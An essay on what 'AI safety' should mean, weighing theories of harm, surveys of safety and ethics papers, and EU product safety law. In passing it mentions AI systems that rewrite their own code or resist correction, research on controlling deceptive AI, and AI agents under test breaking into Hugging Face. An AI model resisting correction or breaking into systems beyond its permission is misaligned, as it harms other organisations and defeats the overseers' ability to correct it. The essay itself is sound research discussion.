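The counterfactual account has trouble with harms that would have happened anyway. Suppose two agencies each run a fraud-detection model, and both models wrongly flag the same family. Either flag alone is enough to stop the family's payments, so neither model leaves the family worse off than it would otherwise have been. On a simple counterfactual account, then, neither model harms the family. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) says that the comparative account faces counterexamples "that seem fatal". On causal accounts, which *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) surveys,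 an event harms a person if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for that person. These accounts require a theory of which states of affairs are harms, and many use a counterfactual comparison for that.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of harm. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) announces a new paper that criticises counterfactual accounts while describing them as dominant. Lawmakers use the word anyway. According to *Quantifying Harm*, the draft of the European Union's AI Act referred to "harm" or "harmful" more than 29 times.

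People's theories of harm also determine whether they count a wrong that makes nobody worse off as a harm. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, describes Seana Shiffrin's account, on which a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. A warehouse worker whose every movement is dictated by an AI system might earn as much as before and be no more tired, but hate being directed by a machine. Shiffrin's account gives a reason to say that the system harms her, while someone who compares only incomes and injuries would deny it. Research on giving her more control would therefore be AI safety under Shiffrin's account but not under the other view.

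Future people raise a different problem. Suppose AI reorganises work so thoroughly that people move to different cities, meet different partners and have different children. Two centuries later, their descendants live under constant surveillance. These descendants would never have existed if AI had developed differently, so AI has not made them worse off than they would have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Gardner (2014) argues that a non-comparative account of harming fails to solve it, and defends an "existence account" instead. Someone who rejects every such solution might still think it wrong to create that future, but couldn't say it is wrong because it harms the people who live in it.

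People also disagree about whose interests count. If a poultry company uses AI to keep more hens in less space, someone who gives weight to animal suffering will see harm from AI, while someone else may see cheaper eggs. AI systems themselves might one day have interests. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 57% of AI experts agreed that future AIs may deserve to count morally for their own sake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition covers harm from developing AI, so if AIs do count morally, a training method that made a system suffer would be an AI safety problem. Someone who thinks machines can't suffer would call research on preventing such suffering a waste of time.

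People who build safety tests often hide such disagreements by averaging them. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark built around conflicting judgements of harm, criticises treating disagreement between raters as noise. If 55 of 100 raters call a chatbot's joke about religion harmful, a majority rule labels it harmful, and the label doesn't show that the other 45 disagreed.

A definition could avoid choosing a moral theory by including anything that counts as harm under at least one widely held moral view. This would probably win wide support, but it would also include much of the research on power and legitimacy that Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude. Or it could include only what counts as harm under all the main views, such as death, injury and destitution. The lending audit would probably qualify, since a wrongly refused loan usually leaves the applicant worse off, but harm to animals and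 AI systems would be left to other fields. Either rule is easier to endorse than a definition that rests on one unstated theory.

### Two projects, four moral views

Even people who agree that two projects both reduce harm may rank them differently. In this invented example, the foundation can afford one of them:

- **Project A** corrects a benefits agency's AI model and prevents 20,000 unjust refusals.
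- **Project B** reduces the chance of an AI-related disaster that would kill a million people from 1.0% to 0.9%. The reduction is 0.1 percentage points, so the project averts an expected 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths.

The utilitarian adds up expected welfare. Suppose a death reduces welfare by 40 units, one for each year of life lost on average, and a refusal reduces it by one unit. Project A then prevents a loss of 20,000 units and project B an expected loss of 40,000, so she chooses B. But if refusals often lead to eviction and each reduces welfare by three units, A prevents a loss of 60,000 units and she chooses A. The two projects are equal when a refusal reduces welfare by two units. Her ranking therefore depends on how bad it is to be refused as well as on her moral theory.

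Other people limit how far small harms can add up. They think that no number of headaches is as bad as one death. If they compare refusals with actual deaths and regard a refusal as minor by comparison, they will choose project B, even if A prevented 20 million refusals. But they might instead compare what each person can expect before anyone knows whether the disaster will happen. Each of the million people at risk gains a 1-in-1,000 chance of avoiding a loss of 40 units, which is worth 0.04 units. Each claimant avoids a certain loss of one unit, which is 25 times as much. People who compare claims this way will choose project A.

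The human rights lawyer is likely to choose A, because the claimants are entitled to the money and the state is wronging them now. Project B, by contrast, has a 999-in-1,000 chance of making no difference to whether the disaster happens. She might change her mind if a company is creating the danger without the consent of the million people it puts at risk, because she could regard that as a violation of their rights.

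The priest gives extra weight to helping the worst off. If he counts each unit of welfare three times when it goes to a poor claimant, project A is worth 60,000 and B only 40,000. But he may decide that someone who dies at 35 is worse off, over a whole life, than someone who is poor but lives to 80. If he gives deaths the same triple weight, B is worth 120,000, more than A.

Both projects reduce harm on all four views, so people who hold any of these views could accept the all-harms definition. But they couldn't use it to choose a project, because ranking projects by merit, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, requires a way to compare a refusal with a death. Under the engineering definition, whoever decides which risks are acceptable has to make much the same comparison.

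The other definitions are harder for some of these people to endorse. The catastrophic-harm definition includes only project B. The lawyer could accept it as the name of a specialism, just as she accepts that oncologists don't treat broken legs, but she would object if a government put all its money for reducing AI harm into "AI safety". A core definition that emphasises rare disasters would include both projects and place B at the centre. She will reject this definition if "centre" means the most important work, but she has less reason to object if it means problems that more capable AI won't solve by itself, because that doesn't depend on whose suffering matters most.

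### Does concern about catastrophe require longtermism?

Whether only longtermists could accept the catastrophic-harm definition, as critics sometimes say, depends on what "catastrophe" means. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe broadly as any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, even if people survive. For example, a disaster might leave ten million people living peacefully in farming villages for the next million years, with no prospect of anything else. Someone who hopes that humanity will settle other planets may think that almost everything of value has been lost, while someone who values a simple life in a stable community may see no catastrophe apart from the deaths that led to it.

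In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the study of existential risk for relying on such judgements. They say its dominant approach combines longtermism, utilitarian ethics and the hope of a technologically transformed humanity, and that most people don't share this outlook. They want researchers to study human extinction separately from the question of why it would be bad, and decisions about these risks to be more democratic. Their criticism applies most strongly to definitions that refer to "potential", and much less to a definition that refers to the death of everyone alive.

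Ordinary reasoning about public spending is enough to justify concern about catastrophic risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis would support far more spending on this risk than governments now undertake. Suppose, for illustration, that a country of 300 million people values preventing one expected death at $10 million, and a programme would reduce the chance that everyone there dies in the next decade by 1 in 100,000. The programme would prevent an expected 3,000 deaths, so it would be worth up to $30 billion even if future generations were given no weight.

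Longtermism still affects how much to spend. If the programme cost $100 billion, it would fail this kind of cost-benefit analysis, while a longtermist might think it cheap. People can also reject the probability estimate, which matters as much here as in a longtermist calculation. But that disagreement is about facts, so two people with identical moral views could have it.

The catastrophic-harm definition doesn't require longtermism if it refers to extinction or a large number of deaths, as the Californian and New York laws do. It comes closer to requiring a contested view of the future if it includes every permanent loss of potential. A definition that covers permanent dictatorship is somewhere in between, because people with very different hopes for humanity can agree that this would be terrible.

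Some people would disagree even with the version about extinction. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that we should prepare for AI to succeed humanity rather than fear it. The philosopher David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, and would prefer humanity to die out by having no more children. Neither view implies that it would be acceptable for machines to kill eight billion people. Someone who welcomes AI successors could want a peaceful handover and support research to prevent a massacre. Such a person would disagree more sharply with many AI safety researchers about a gradual and irreversible loss of human control, which they might welcome but those researchers treat as a catastrophe in itself.

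### What people have signed

Public statements provide some evidence about whether people with different outlooks can agree in practice. A one-sentence statement in 2023 called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the environmental campaigner Bill McKibben. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

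These people are very unlikely to share a moral theory, so the statements are evidence against the claim that only longtermists worry about catastrophe from AI. The 2025 statement resembles the agreements on particular practices that Sunstein describes, because its signatories endorse a specific rule without giving a common reason for it. The 2023 statement is more abstract. The company heads who signed it went on building more powerful systems, while other signatories wanted them to stop.

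The signatures don't show how many people would refuse to sign, because organisers publish only supporters' names. A survey can also count people who disagree. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 77% of the experts agreed that "technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks". Agreement was high among safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Only 17% agreed that safety work slows progress and wastes time. But a researcher can be concerned with catastrophic risks and still spend most of her week on something else, so the answers are weak evidence of priorities.

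Neither the statements nor these survey questions covered which work counts as AI safety. Bannon and Rice could agree about superintelligence but disagree about whether the lending audit is safety research. Researchers could learn more by giving such people short descriptions of ten projects, including the audit, and asking them first which belong to AI safety and then which they would fund.

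## Which definition fits the research actually done?

Several teams have collected AI safety papers and counted how many cover each topic. These counts could show which definition best fits the field's practice. But a team has to decide what AI safety is before it can collect papers, so its results partly reflect the definition it started with.

A definition can fit the research badly by leaving out work that people do under the name "AI safety", or by including work that nobody does under that name.

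### What a database search found

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) challenged the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two large indexes of academic research, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained both a term for AI, such as "machine learning", and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to mention something related to designing, training, running or deleting a system, but common words such as "model" and "data" were enough.

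The search produced 2,666 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, showed no clear interest in making it safe, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

They sorted these papers into eight types of risk, listed here from the most common to the least:

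- noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples
- lack of monitoring, when nobody can tell how a model reaches its answers or whether it violates privacy
- system misspecification, when developers misunderstand what a system has to do
- lack of control enforcement, when a system's goals don't match what people want
- unsafe exploration, when a system does something dangerous while learning by trial and error
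- adversarial attacks, when someone designs inputs or corrupts training data to make a model fail
- non-stationary distributions, when conditions change over time
- undesirable behaviour, such as a system that rewrites its own code or resists correction

The papers on superintelligence and extinction belong to the smallest group. Most of the other papers deal with problems in systems that people already build. The most common research method is to develop algorithms and test them in experiments.

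Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the field needs a pluralistic definition that allows for many kinds of risk and many motives for studying them. They think that tying AI safety to existential risk excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons and misleads the public about what the field does. People who doubt predictions of extinction may also resist useful safety measures. They present AI safety as a continuation of the work that made aircraft and medicines safer, and say it should still include existential risk.

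The search terms partly determined these results. In statistics, a "robust" method copes with noisy data and outliers, so a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on those topics. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appeared together, one of the four main clusters concerned standard classification methods, such as random forests, which people also use for ordinary tasks such as filtering spam. The search had no terms for fairness, bias or privacy, so it would have found the lending audit only if the auditors had used a word like "robust".

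The review also missed much of the research on existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and all the discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where some researchers in the field develop many of their ideas. They finished searching on November 1, 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so they probably included little of the research on chatbots.

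The review shows that many researchers work on making present-day AI systems safe, but not that they consider themselves AI safety researchers. A statistician who trains a classifier to ignore mislabelled photographs may never have heard of the field. Her paper is evidence for a wide definition only if her work already counts as AI safety, which is the point in dispute.

The field looks different depending on the sources. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with people in the AI safety community, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions included what people in an imagined future had done to prevent a catastrophe, and which research would reduce existential risk the most. Someone who relied only on these interviews would think the field was all about catastrophe, whereas the database search alone might suggest it was mostly about unreliable data.

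Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh described the field differently when they changed their sources. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they added 1,397 papers to the 383 from their review and found that AI safety had mainly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities, while AI ethics had concentrated on injustice and tangible harms. The field had changed between the two searches, which ended 20 months apart. But nearly four-fifths of the second collection came from a list of laboratories and individuals already known for AI safety, which probably explains some of the difference.

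### Two camps of co-authors

Researchers can also study the field's boundary by looking at who works with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

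They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of keywords from both lists. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. Suppose the abstract of the lending audit contains three ethics keywords, "algorithmic bias", "group fairness" and "disparate impact", and no safety keywords. The audit scores 0 and counts as pure ethics. If the abstract also mentions "testing", which is on the safety list, the score rises to 0.25 and the audit counts as mixed.

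About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% were pure ethics and fewer than 10% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller then scored authors based on their papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. They included only people with at least two papers, to avoid filling the network with newcomers who had few connections. They report that 83.1% of the links were between authors in the same camp.

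This figure is hard to interpret because an author's camp depends on the same papers that create the links. Two people who write only with each other automatically get the same score, so their link counts as one within a camp. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't be linked at all, because their joint paper would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. The remaining 16.9% of links, those between camps, must therefore involve authors with mixed records whom the calculation placed in one camp or the other. Authors with mixed records make up 51% of the network.

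Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, and found that the real network was significantly more divided than the shuffled ones. But shuffling breaks the connection between authors' labels and the papers they share, so some of the difference would appear even if researchers ignored the divide between safety and ethics when choosing co-authors.

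Their other main finding is that a few people connect the two camps. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and the 5% of authors with the most co-authors appeared on 88.1% of them. (The abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.) With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. In almost any academic network, the shortest chains between researchers tend to include someone with many co-authors.

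They also calculated the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of five links or fewer. It was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% for pairs with one researcher from each camp, and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

The divide is probably real, because people who use such different vocabularies are likely to read and cite different work. But the network can't show whether safety and ethics are two fields or one field with two specialisms, since researchers might rarely collaborate in either case. Roytburg and Miller favour bringing safety and ethics together and praise the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI for trying. They add that even this conference's calls for papers still tend to put the two in separate tracks.

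### Other rules for deciding what counts

More recent studies use rules ranging from the all-harms definition to something close to the catastrophic-harm definition. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a survey of 210 benchmarks, treats any effort to reduce harm from AI as AI safety, whether immediate or distant, physical or social. Its search terms include "fairness", "bias" and "privacy", and a reusable test for biased loan decisions would qualify.

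*Studying People to Study AI* lets researchers decide whether their own work counts. The 93 experts it surveyed qualified if they considered their work relevant to AI safety and ethics, which the study treats as one broad community. This rule avoids excluding people with unusual backgrounds. But the study recruited mainly through the conference that Roytburg and Miller praise, so people comfortable with combining the two subjects were more likely to take part. The bank's auditors could have joined, but their answers wouldn't show whether they thought of the audit as safety or ethics.

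Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They deliberately defined AI safety narrowly, counting a paper if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this definition because it resembles the one in AI companies' own safety policies. Research on bias in language models usually went under ethics, and general work on reliability had its own category.

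The study found 2,182 safety papers. Safety grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

Silva and Oduro also looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Only 27.3% of them were safety papers by Silva and Oduro's rule, and most of the rest were classified as reliability or general machine learning. The two teams agreed much more about ethics, with 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers staying in that category. Both teams used abstracts from many of the same conferences, so they disagreed about safety mainly because they defined it differently.

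These counts therefore can't settle where the boundary is, but they do show that interpretability and attacks on language models fall well inside it. Both teams count this work as AI safety, although one uses a broad rule and the other a narrow one, so a definition that excluded it would not fit practice.

### Ten projects under four definitions

Applying the definitions to particular projects shows where they differ. In the table, adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, and scalable oversight is supervision of AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Compute licensing would require companies to get government permission before using very large amounts of computing power. AI welfare research is the study of whether AI systems can suffer and how to avoid making them suffer.

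The table uses the strict engineering definition, which requires engineering methods, and a catastrophic-harm definition that covers present and future systems. The core definition includes the same projects as the all-harms definition, so the last column shows only where a project would fall if it qualified. "Centre" means that better capabilities are unlikely to solve the problem the project addresses.

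| Project | All-harms | Catastrophic-harm | Engineering | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Yes | Depends on aim | Yes | Centre |
| Interpretability | Depends on aim | Depends on aim | Depends on use | Centre |
| Scalable oversight | Yes | Usually | Depends on use | Centre |
| Bioweapon evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Centre |
| Lending audit | Depends on aim | No | Depends which harms count | Probably centre |
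| Reducing factual errors | Depends on aim | Rarely | Yes | Edge |
| Theory of power-seeking | Yes | Yes | No | Centre |
| Chatbots and teenage mental health | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Compute licensing | Yes | Usually | Disputed | Unclear |
| AI welfare | If AI can be harmed | Only at vast scale | No | Unclear |

Bioweapon evaluations are the only project that clearly fits the first three definitions and is central to the fourth. Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities, and one about biological risk. They take such low numbers as a sign that the field neglects the catastrophes used to justify it. But they excluded workshops, preprints and company reports, and developers often publish these tests in reports on their own models. The low numbers may therefore reflect where this work is published more than how much of it is done.

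### The difficult cells

Interpretability is the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's safety category, with 761 papers. They counted any interpretability research that gave general insight into how models work, even if it involved only a toy model. But the all-harms definition requires an aim of preventing harm, and only 2% of the interpretability abstracts mention harm to people or social groups. Across all safety papers, 37% of abstracts mention no harm of any kind.

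Supporters of the all-harms definition can reply that abstracts are short and researchers may leave out motives their colleagues take for granted. A cancer biologist doesn't begin every paper by saying that cancer kills people. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the definition harder to apply, because a funder would have to ask the researchers why they did the work.

Under the engineering definition, whether interpretability research counts as AI safety depends on how people use it. Suppose a team discovers which parts of the hospital's triage model respond to a patient's age, and the hospital uses the finding in its safety case to show that the model doesn't neglect the elderly. The finding is then part of safety engineering, but it wouldn't be if nobody had used it.

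Researchers differ on whether work on factual errors counts as AI safety. Roytburg and Miller list "truthfulness" and "honesty" as safety keywords. Silva and Oduro group truthfulness with reliability, so that ordinary improvements in models wouldn't count as progress on safety. Each choice suits some cases. Stopping a chatbot from inventing drug doses prevents harm, while stopping it from inventing football scores mostly improves a product. The all-harms definition can separate these cases by the aim of the work, but a count based on abstracts usually can't.

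Research on chatbots and teenage mental health fits poorly with current safety research, partly because of its method. To learn whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier, researchers have to study teenagers. Silva and Oduro found that only 1.1% of safety papers used studies of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. *Studying People to Study AI* also found that technical researchers tend to value such studies less. A definition that followed practice closely might exclude this research because of its method, even though almost anyone would consider a teenager's suicide after months of bad advice from a chatbot a safety failure.

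The core definition doesn't help much here. A more capable chatbot might notice sooner that a teenager is in danger and tell him to call a doctor. It might also be better company, so he spends even less time with his friends. Whether the problem is central or peripheral to AI safety depends on which effect is stronger and on what the company trains the chatbot to do.

Compute licensing is a hard case for a different reason. No improvement in AI models could settle who has the right to buy 100,000 chips, but the same is true of nearly every legal question about preventing harm from AI, and placing them all at the centre of the field would surely be too broad. The core definition's criterion works best for technical problems. For laws, its supporters need another test, such as whether companies would solve the problem without being forced to.

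Researchers also classify governance inconsistently. Roytburg and Miller instructed their language model to put AI governance under ethics. Silva and Oduro split it, with 21 papers on policy and governance under safety and 140 on regulation and standards under ethics. A proposal to license computing power might be classified as safety if its authors wrote about pandemics, or as ethics if they wrote about human rights.

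Because the definition uses the word "aim", research on preventing AI suffering can count as AI safety even if AI systems cannot suffer. The researchers are still trying to prevent harm, just as people who search a collapsed building are doing rescue work even if it turns out that nobody was inside. The conditional entry for AI welfare in the table could therefore become a plain "yes".

But this reasoning would also count someone who wanted to stop AI from harming ghosts as working on AI safety. Requiring a reasonable prospect of preventing harm would exclude that work, but people who are certain that machines can't suffer would say that it excludes AI welfare too. The classifications reflect this uncertainty. Roytburg and Miller's instructions put the moral status of AI under ethics, while Silva and Oduro list AI welfare as a safety topic and found one paper on it.

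### Which definitions leave out too much or too little?

The all-harms and core definitions exclude the least, because each can include all ten projects, though some only under certain conditions. The catastrophic-harm definition excludes the lending audit and the work on teenagers, and it can include most of the field's technical work only if researchers' aims count. The strict engineering definition excludes the theory of power-seeking, which dates back to the field's beginnings.

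The all-harms definition does worse on the other kind of mistake, which is to include work that nobody does under the name "AI safety". Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on race, and only three of their abstracts described the racial harm in the language of safety, either alone or together with the language of ethics. This result doesn't depend on their advance decision to assign most research on bias to ethics, because they recorded the abstracts' vocabulary separately. If the lending audit resembles these papers, the auditors would probably not call it AI safety.

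Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept this evidence, since they want to improve the concept. But not everyone already counts audits of racial bias as AI safety research, so their definition covers more than it has to. That may be a good change, but they need their practical argument about reducing harm to justify it.

The core definition has the same outer boundary, so it is equally broad. Putting some problems at the centre doesn't solve this, because the test of whether better capabilities will help can place a bias audit nearer the centre than work on factual errors. If a supporter chose rare and severe risks as the centre instead, the core would be closer to the public image of AI safety but further from the papers in Silva and Oduro's collection, which mostly concern understanding, attacking and training models.

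### Should a definition follow practice?

What researchers do under the name "AI safety" depends partly on who paid them and whom they met. Ahmed and colleagues describe four activities that built and sustain the existential-risk community: online forums and career advice, attempts to forecast the development of AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who wants to do good, joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the community's forums. If she later writes a paper, the forums will probably have influenced its topic.

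If a definition of AI safety simply follows practice, one donor's preferences can change it. Suppose the FTX Future Fund had spent its money in 2022 on audits of loans, job applications and welfare payments, and had called all of it AI safety. Auditors would now have conferences, careers and prizes under that name. A later survey would find hundreds of audits and conclude that AI safety was largely about discrimination, even though the dangers of AI would be the same as they are now.

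A field's practice can also fall short of its own standards. For much of the twentieth century, researchers often left women out of clinical trials. People could criticise the trials because they understood medicine as treating the sick, and half of the sick were women. If a definition of AI safety only described current research, nobody could use it to say that the field was neglecting something.

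Silva and Oduro make this kind of criticism, drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats white, middle-class men as if they were humanity in general. They think AI safety does something similar when it counts some people's suffering as a catastrophe and Black people's suffering as bias. The numbers alone don't prove this, because researchers who study racism may avoid the word "safety" for their own reasons, such as distrust of the people who use it most. But the criticism makes sense only if AI safety is meant to protect everyone, and that is part of what people mean by the term, whatever they publish.

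A definition still has to fit research practice to some extent. If someone defined AI safety as the study of bank loans, we would say they had changed the subject, even if biased loans were the worst harm that AI caused. A definition should include the work that almost everyone recognises as AI safety, such as making models resist attacks and finding out whether they can help build weapons. When a topic is missing from the field's papers, whether that is a good reason to exclude it depends on why it is missing. If researchers considered the topic and found that it needed different methods and expertise, that is some reason to leave it to another field. If nobody would pay for the research, or if the people who knew most about the topic didn't feel welcome, its absence is very weak evidence about where the boundary should be.

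The lending audit is a mixed case. Fairness researchers have their own conferences, which suit them well, but some have also stayed away from AI safety because they reject its founders' ideas. Another example in Silva and Oduro's collection is much clearer. Several papers report that filters for toxic language, and other methods of making models less harmful, work badly for speakers of African American English. The papers present this as an ethics problem. But if a filter blocks harmless messages because of the writer's dialect, a safety measure is doing harm, and finding that out is AI safety research even if nobody has called it that.

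## What separates AI safety from product safety?

A filter that blocks harmless messages is a faulty product, and companies were correcting faulty products long before anyone spoke of AI safety. Much of what the all-harms and engineering definitions cover could also be described as correcting faulty products. If AI safety were only that, it would not meet the requirement for a distinct focus, and governments could leave it to the officials who already inspect consumer products.

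### From design to recall

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), covers consumer goods where no more specific EU safety law applies. Before selling a folding pushchair, for example, a company must analyse its risks, such as the frame closing on a child's fingers, and keep a written record of them for ten years.

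A company may sell a pushchair only if it poses no more than a minimal, acceptable risk under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Foreseeable use includes things the company doesn't want people to do. Parents hang heavy shopping bags on the handles, so a pushchair that tips over under the weight may be dangerous even if the instructions forbid hanging bags there.

If the pushchair's frame seriously injures a child, the company must report the accident to the authorities. Once it has reason to believe the pushchair is dangerous, it must correct the problem, warn buyers and, where appropriate, recall the product. The recall notice can't play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". Buyers can normally choose between at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and a refund.

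These rules set a minimum, so a pushchair doesn't count as dangerous merely because a safer one is on sale. The regulation leaves out medicines, food and aircraft, which have their own rules, and it defines a product as an "item" without mentioning software. But when authorities judge a product, they must consider any ability it has to learn.

### Defects and compensation

Liability law determines who pays after an injury. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly counts software as a product and covers products that companies first sell or put to use from 9 December 2026. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault.

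A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. A defect may be hard to prove in a complicated AI system, so the directive helps claimants. If a company fails to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

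The directive allows compensation only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. An applicant whom the bank's model wrongly refused has suffered none of these, so it wouldn't help her, however biased the model was.

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The United Kingdom is considering similar changes. The Law Commission's *Product liability* announces a consultation, open until 14 January 2027, on treating AI systems and the design features of online platforms as products.

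Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many courts consult a summary by the American Law Institute (1998), *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability*, which recognises three kinds of defect. A pushchair has a manufacturing defect if one bolt is missing, and a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable danger. It can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate.

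Every copy of an AI model is the same, so someone suing over harm from one will usually have to allege a bad design or a missing warning. To prove a bad design under the *Restatement*, she must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. An engineer can point to a better hinge for a pushchair, but sometimes nobody knows which change in a chatbot's training would have prevented a dangerous answer. AI safety researchers try to find such changes, so their work can influence what courts later treat as a defect.

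### The EU AI Act as product law

The European Union built much of its AI Act on the same model. The Act's first recital describes a common legal framework for developing AI systems, placing them on the market, putting them into service and using them (Council of the EU text). Another recital cites the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common rules for marketing products and checking them afterwards (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

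The EU AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists two ways to qualify as one, including acting as a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that whether a system has a safety function depends on what its provider intends it to do. An AI system meant to keep lift doors from closing on people's arms has a safety function, but one meant only to shorten waiting times doesn't.

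The other way is to work in a sensitive area, such as recruitment, education or credit. The bank's lending model would qualify this way. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), after a postponement in July 2026, the rules for such areas apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. European law will therefore use product safety methods against discrimination, which is not on the traditional list of harms that Fearnley and Habli start from.

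The Act also sets rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with "systemic risk". Officials classify high-risk systems by their intended use, but they classify models with systemic risk by their capabilities and potential impact. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine, which someone could fit to a civilian or military machine.

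The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced models to address large-scale dangers, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information, some about model security and independent testing.

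AI safety got its name partly from worries about losing control of AI, and European companies must now address that risk under a law modelled on the product safety rules for lifts and toys. We therefore cannot separate AI safety from product safety just by asking which laws apply. A better test is whether the central ideas of product safety still work when AI causes harm.

### Four cases

The table applies four of those ideas to two accidents, a security incident and an invented election. "User" means the person or organisation using the AI system.

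| Case | A marketed product? | A defect? | An injured user? | A workable recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi drags a pedestrian | Yes, as a service | Yes | No, a passer-by | Yes |
| A teenager dies by suicide after using a chatbot | Yes | Alleged | Yes | Partly |
| AI agents under test break into Hugging Face | Not in this use | The test fits badly | No, another company | No |
| Many chatbots sway an election | Yes, many | Perhaps none | Not in the legal sense | Hardly |

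In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had responded wrongly to the collision.

Cruise sold rides rather than cars. The General Product Safety Regulation excludes vehicles that a transport company operates for its passengers, so a similar accident in Europe would come under other rules. But the liability directive treats a company that makes a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and it also protects people who aren't customers. Existing law works well for this case. The recall was in one respect easier than one for pushchairs, because engineers could correct every car without asking thousands of owners to return a product.

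Chatbots are a harder case. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, alleging that the app's design had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

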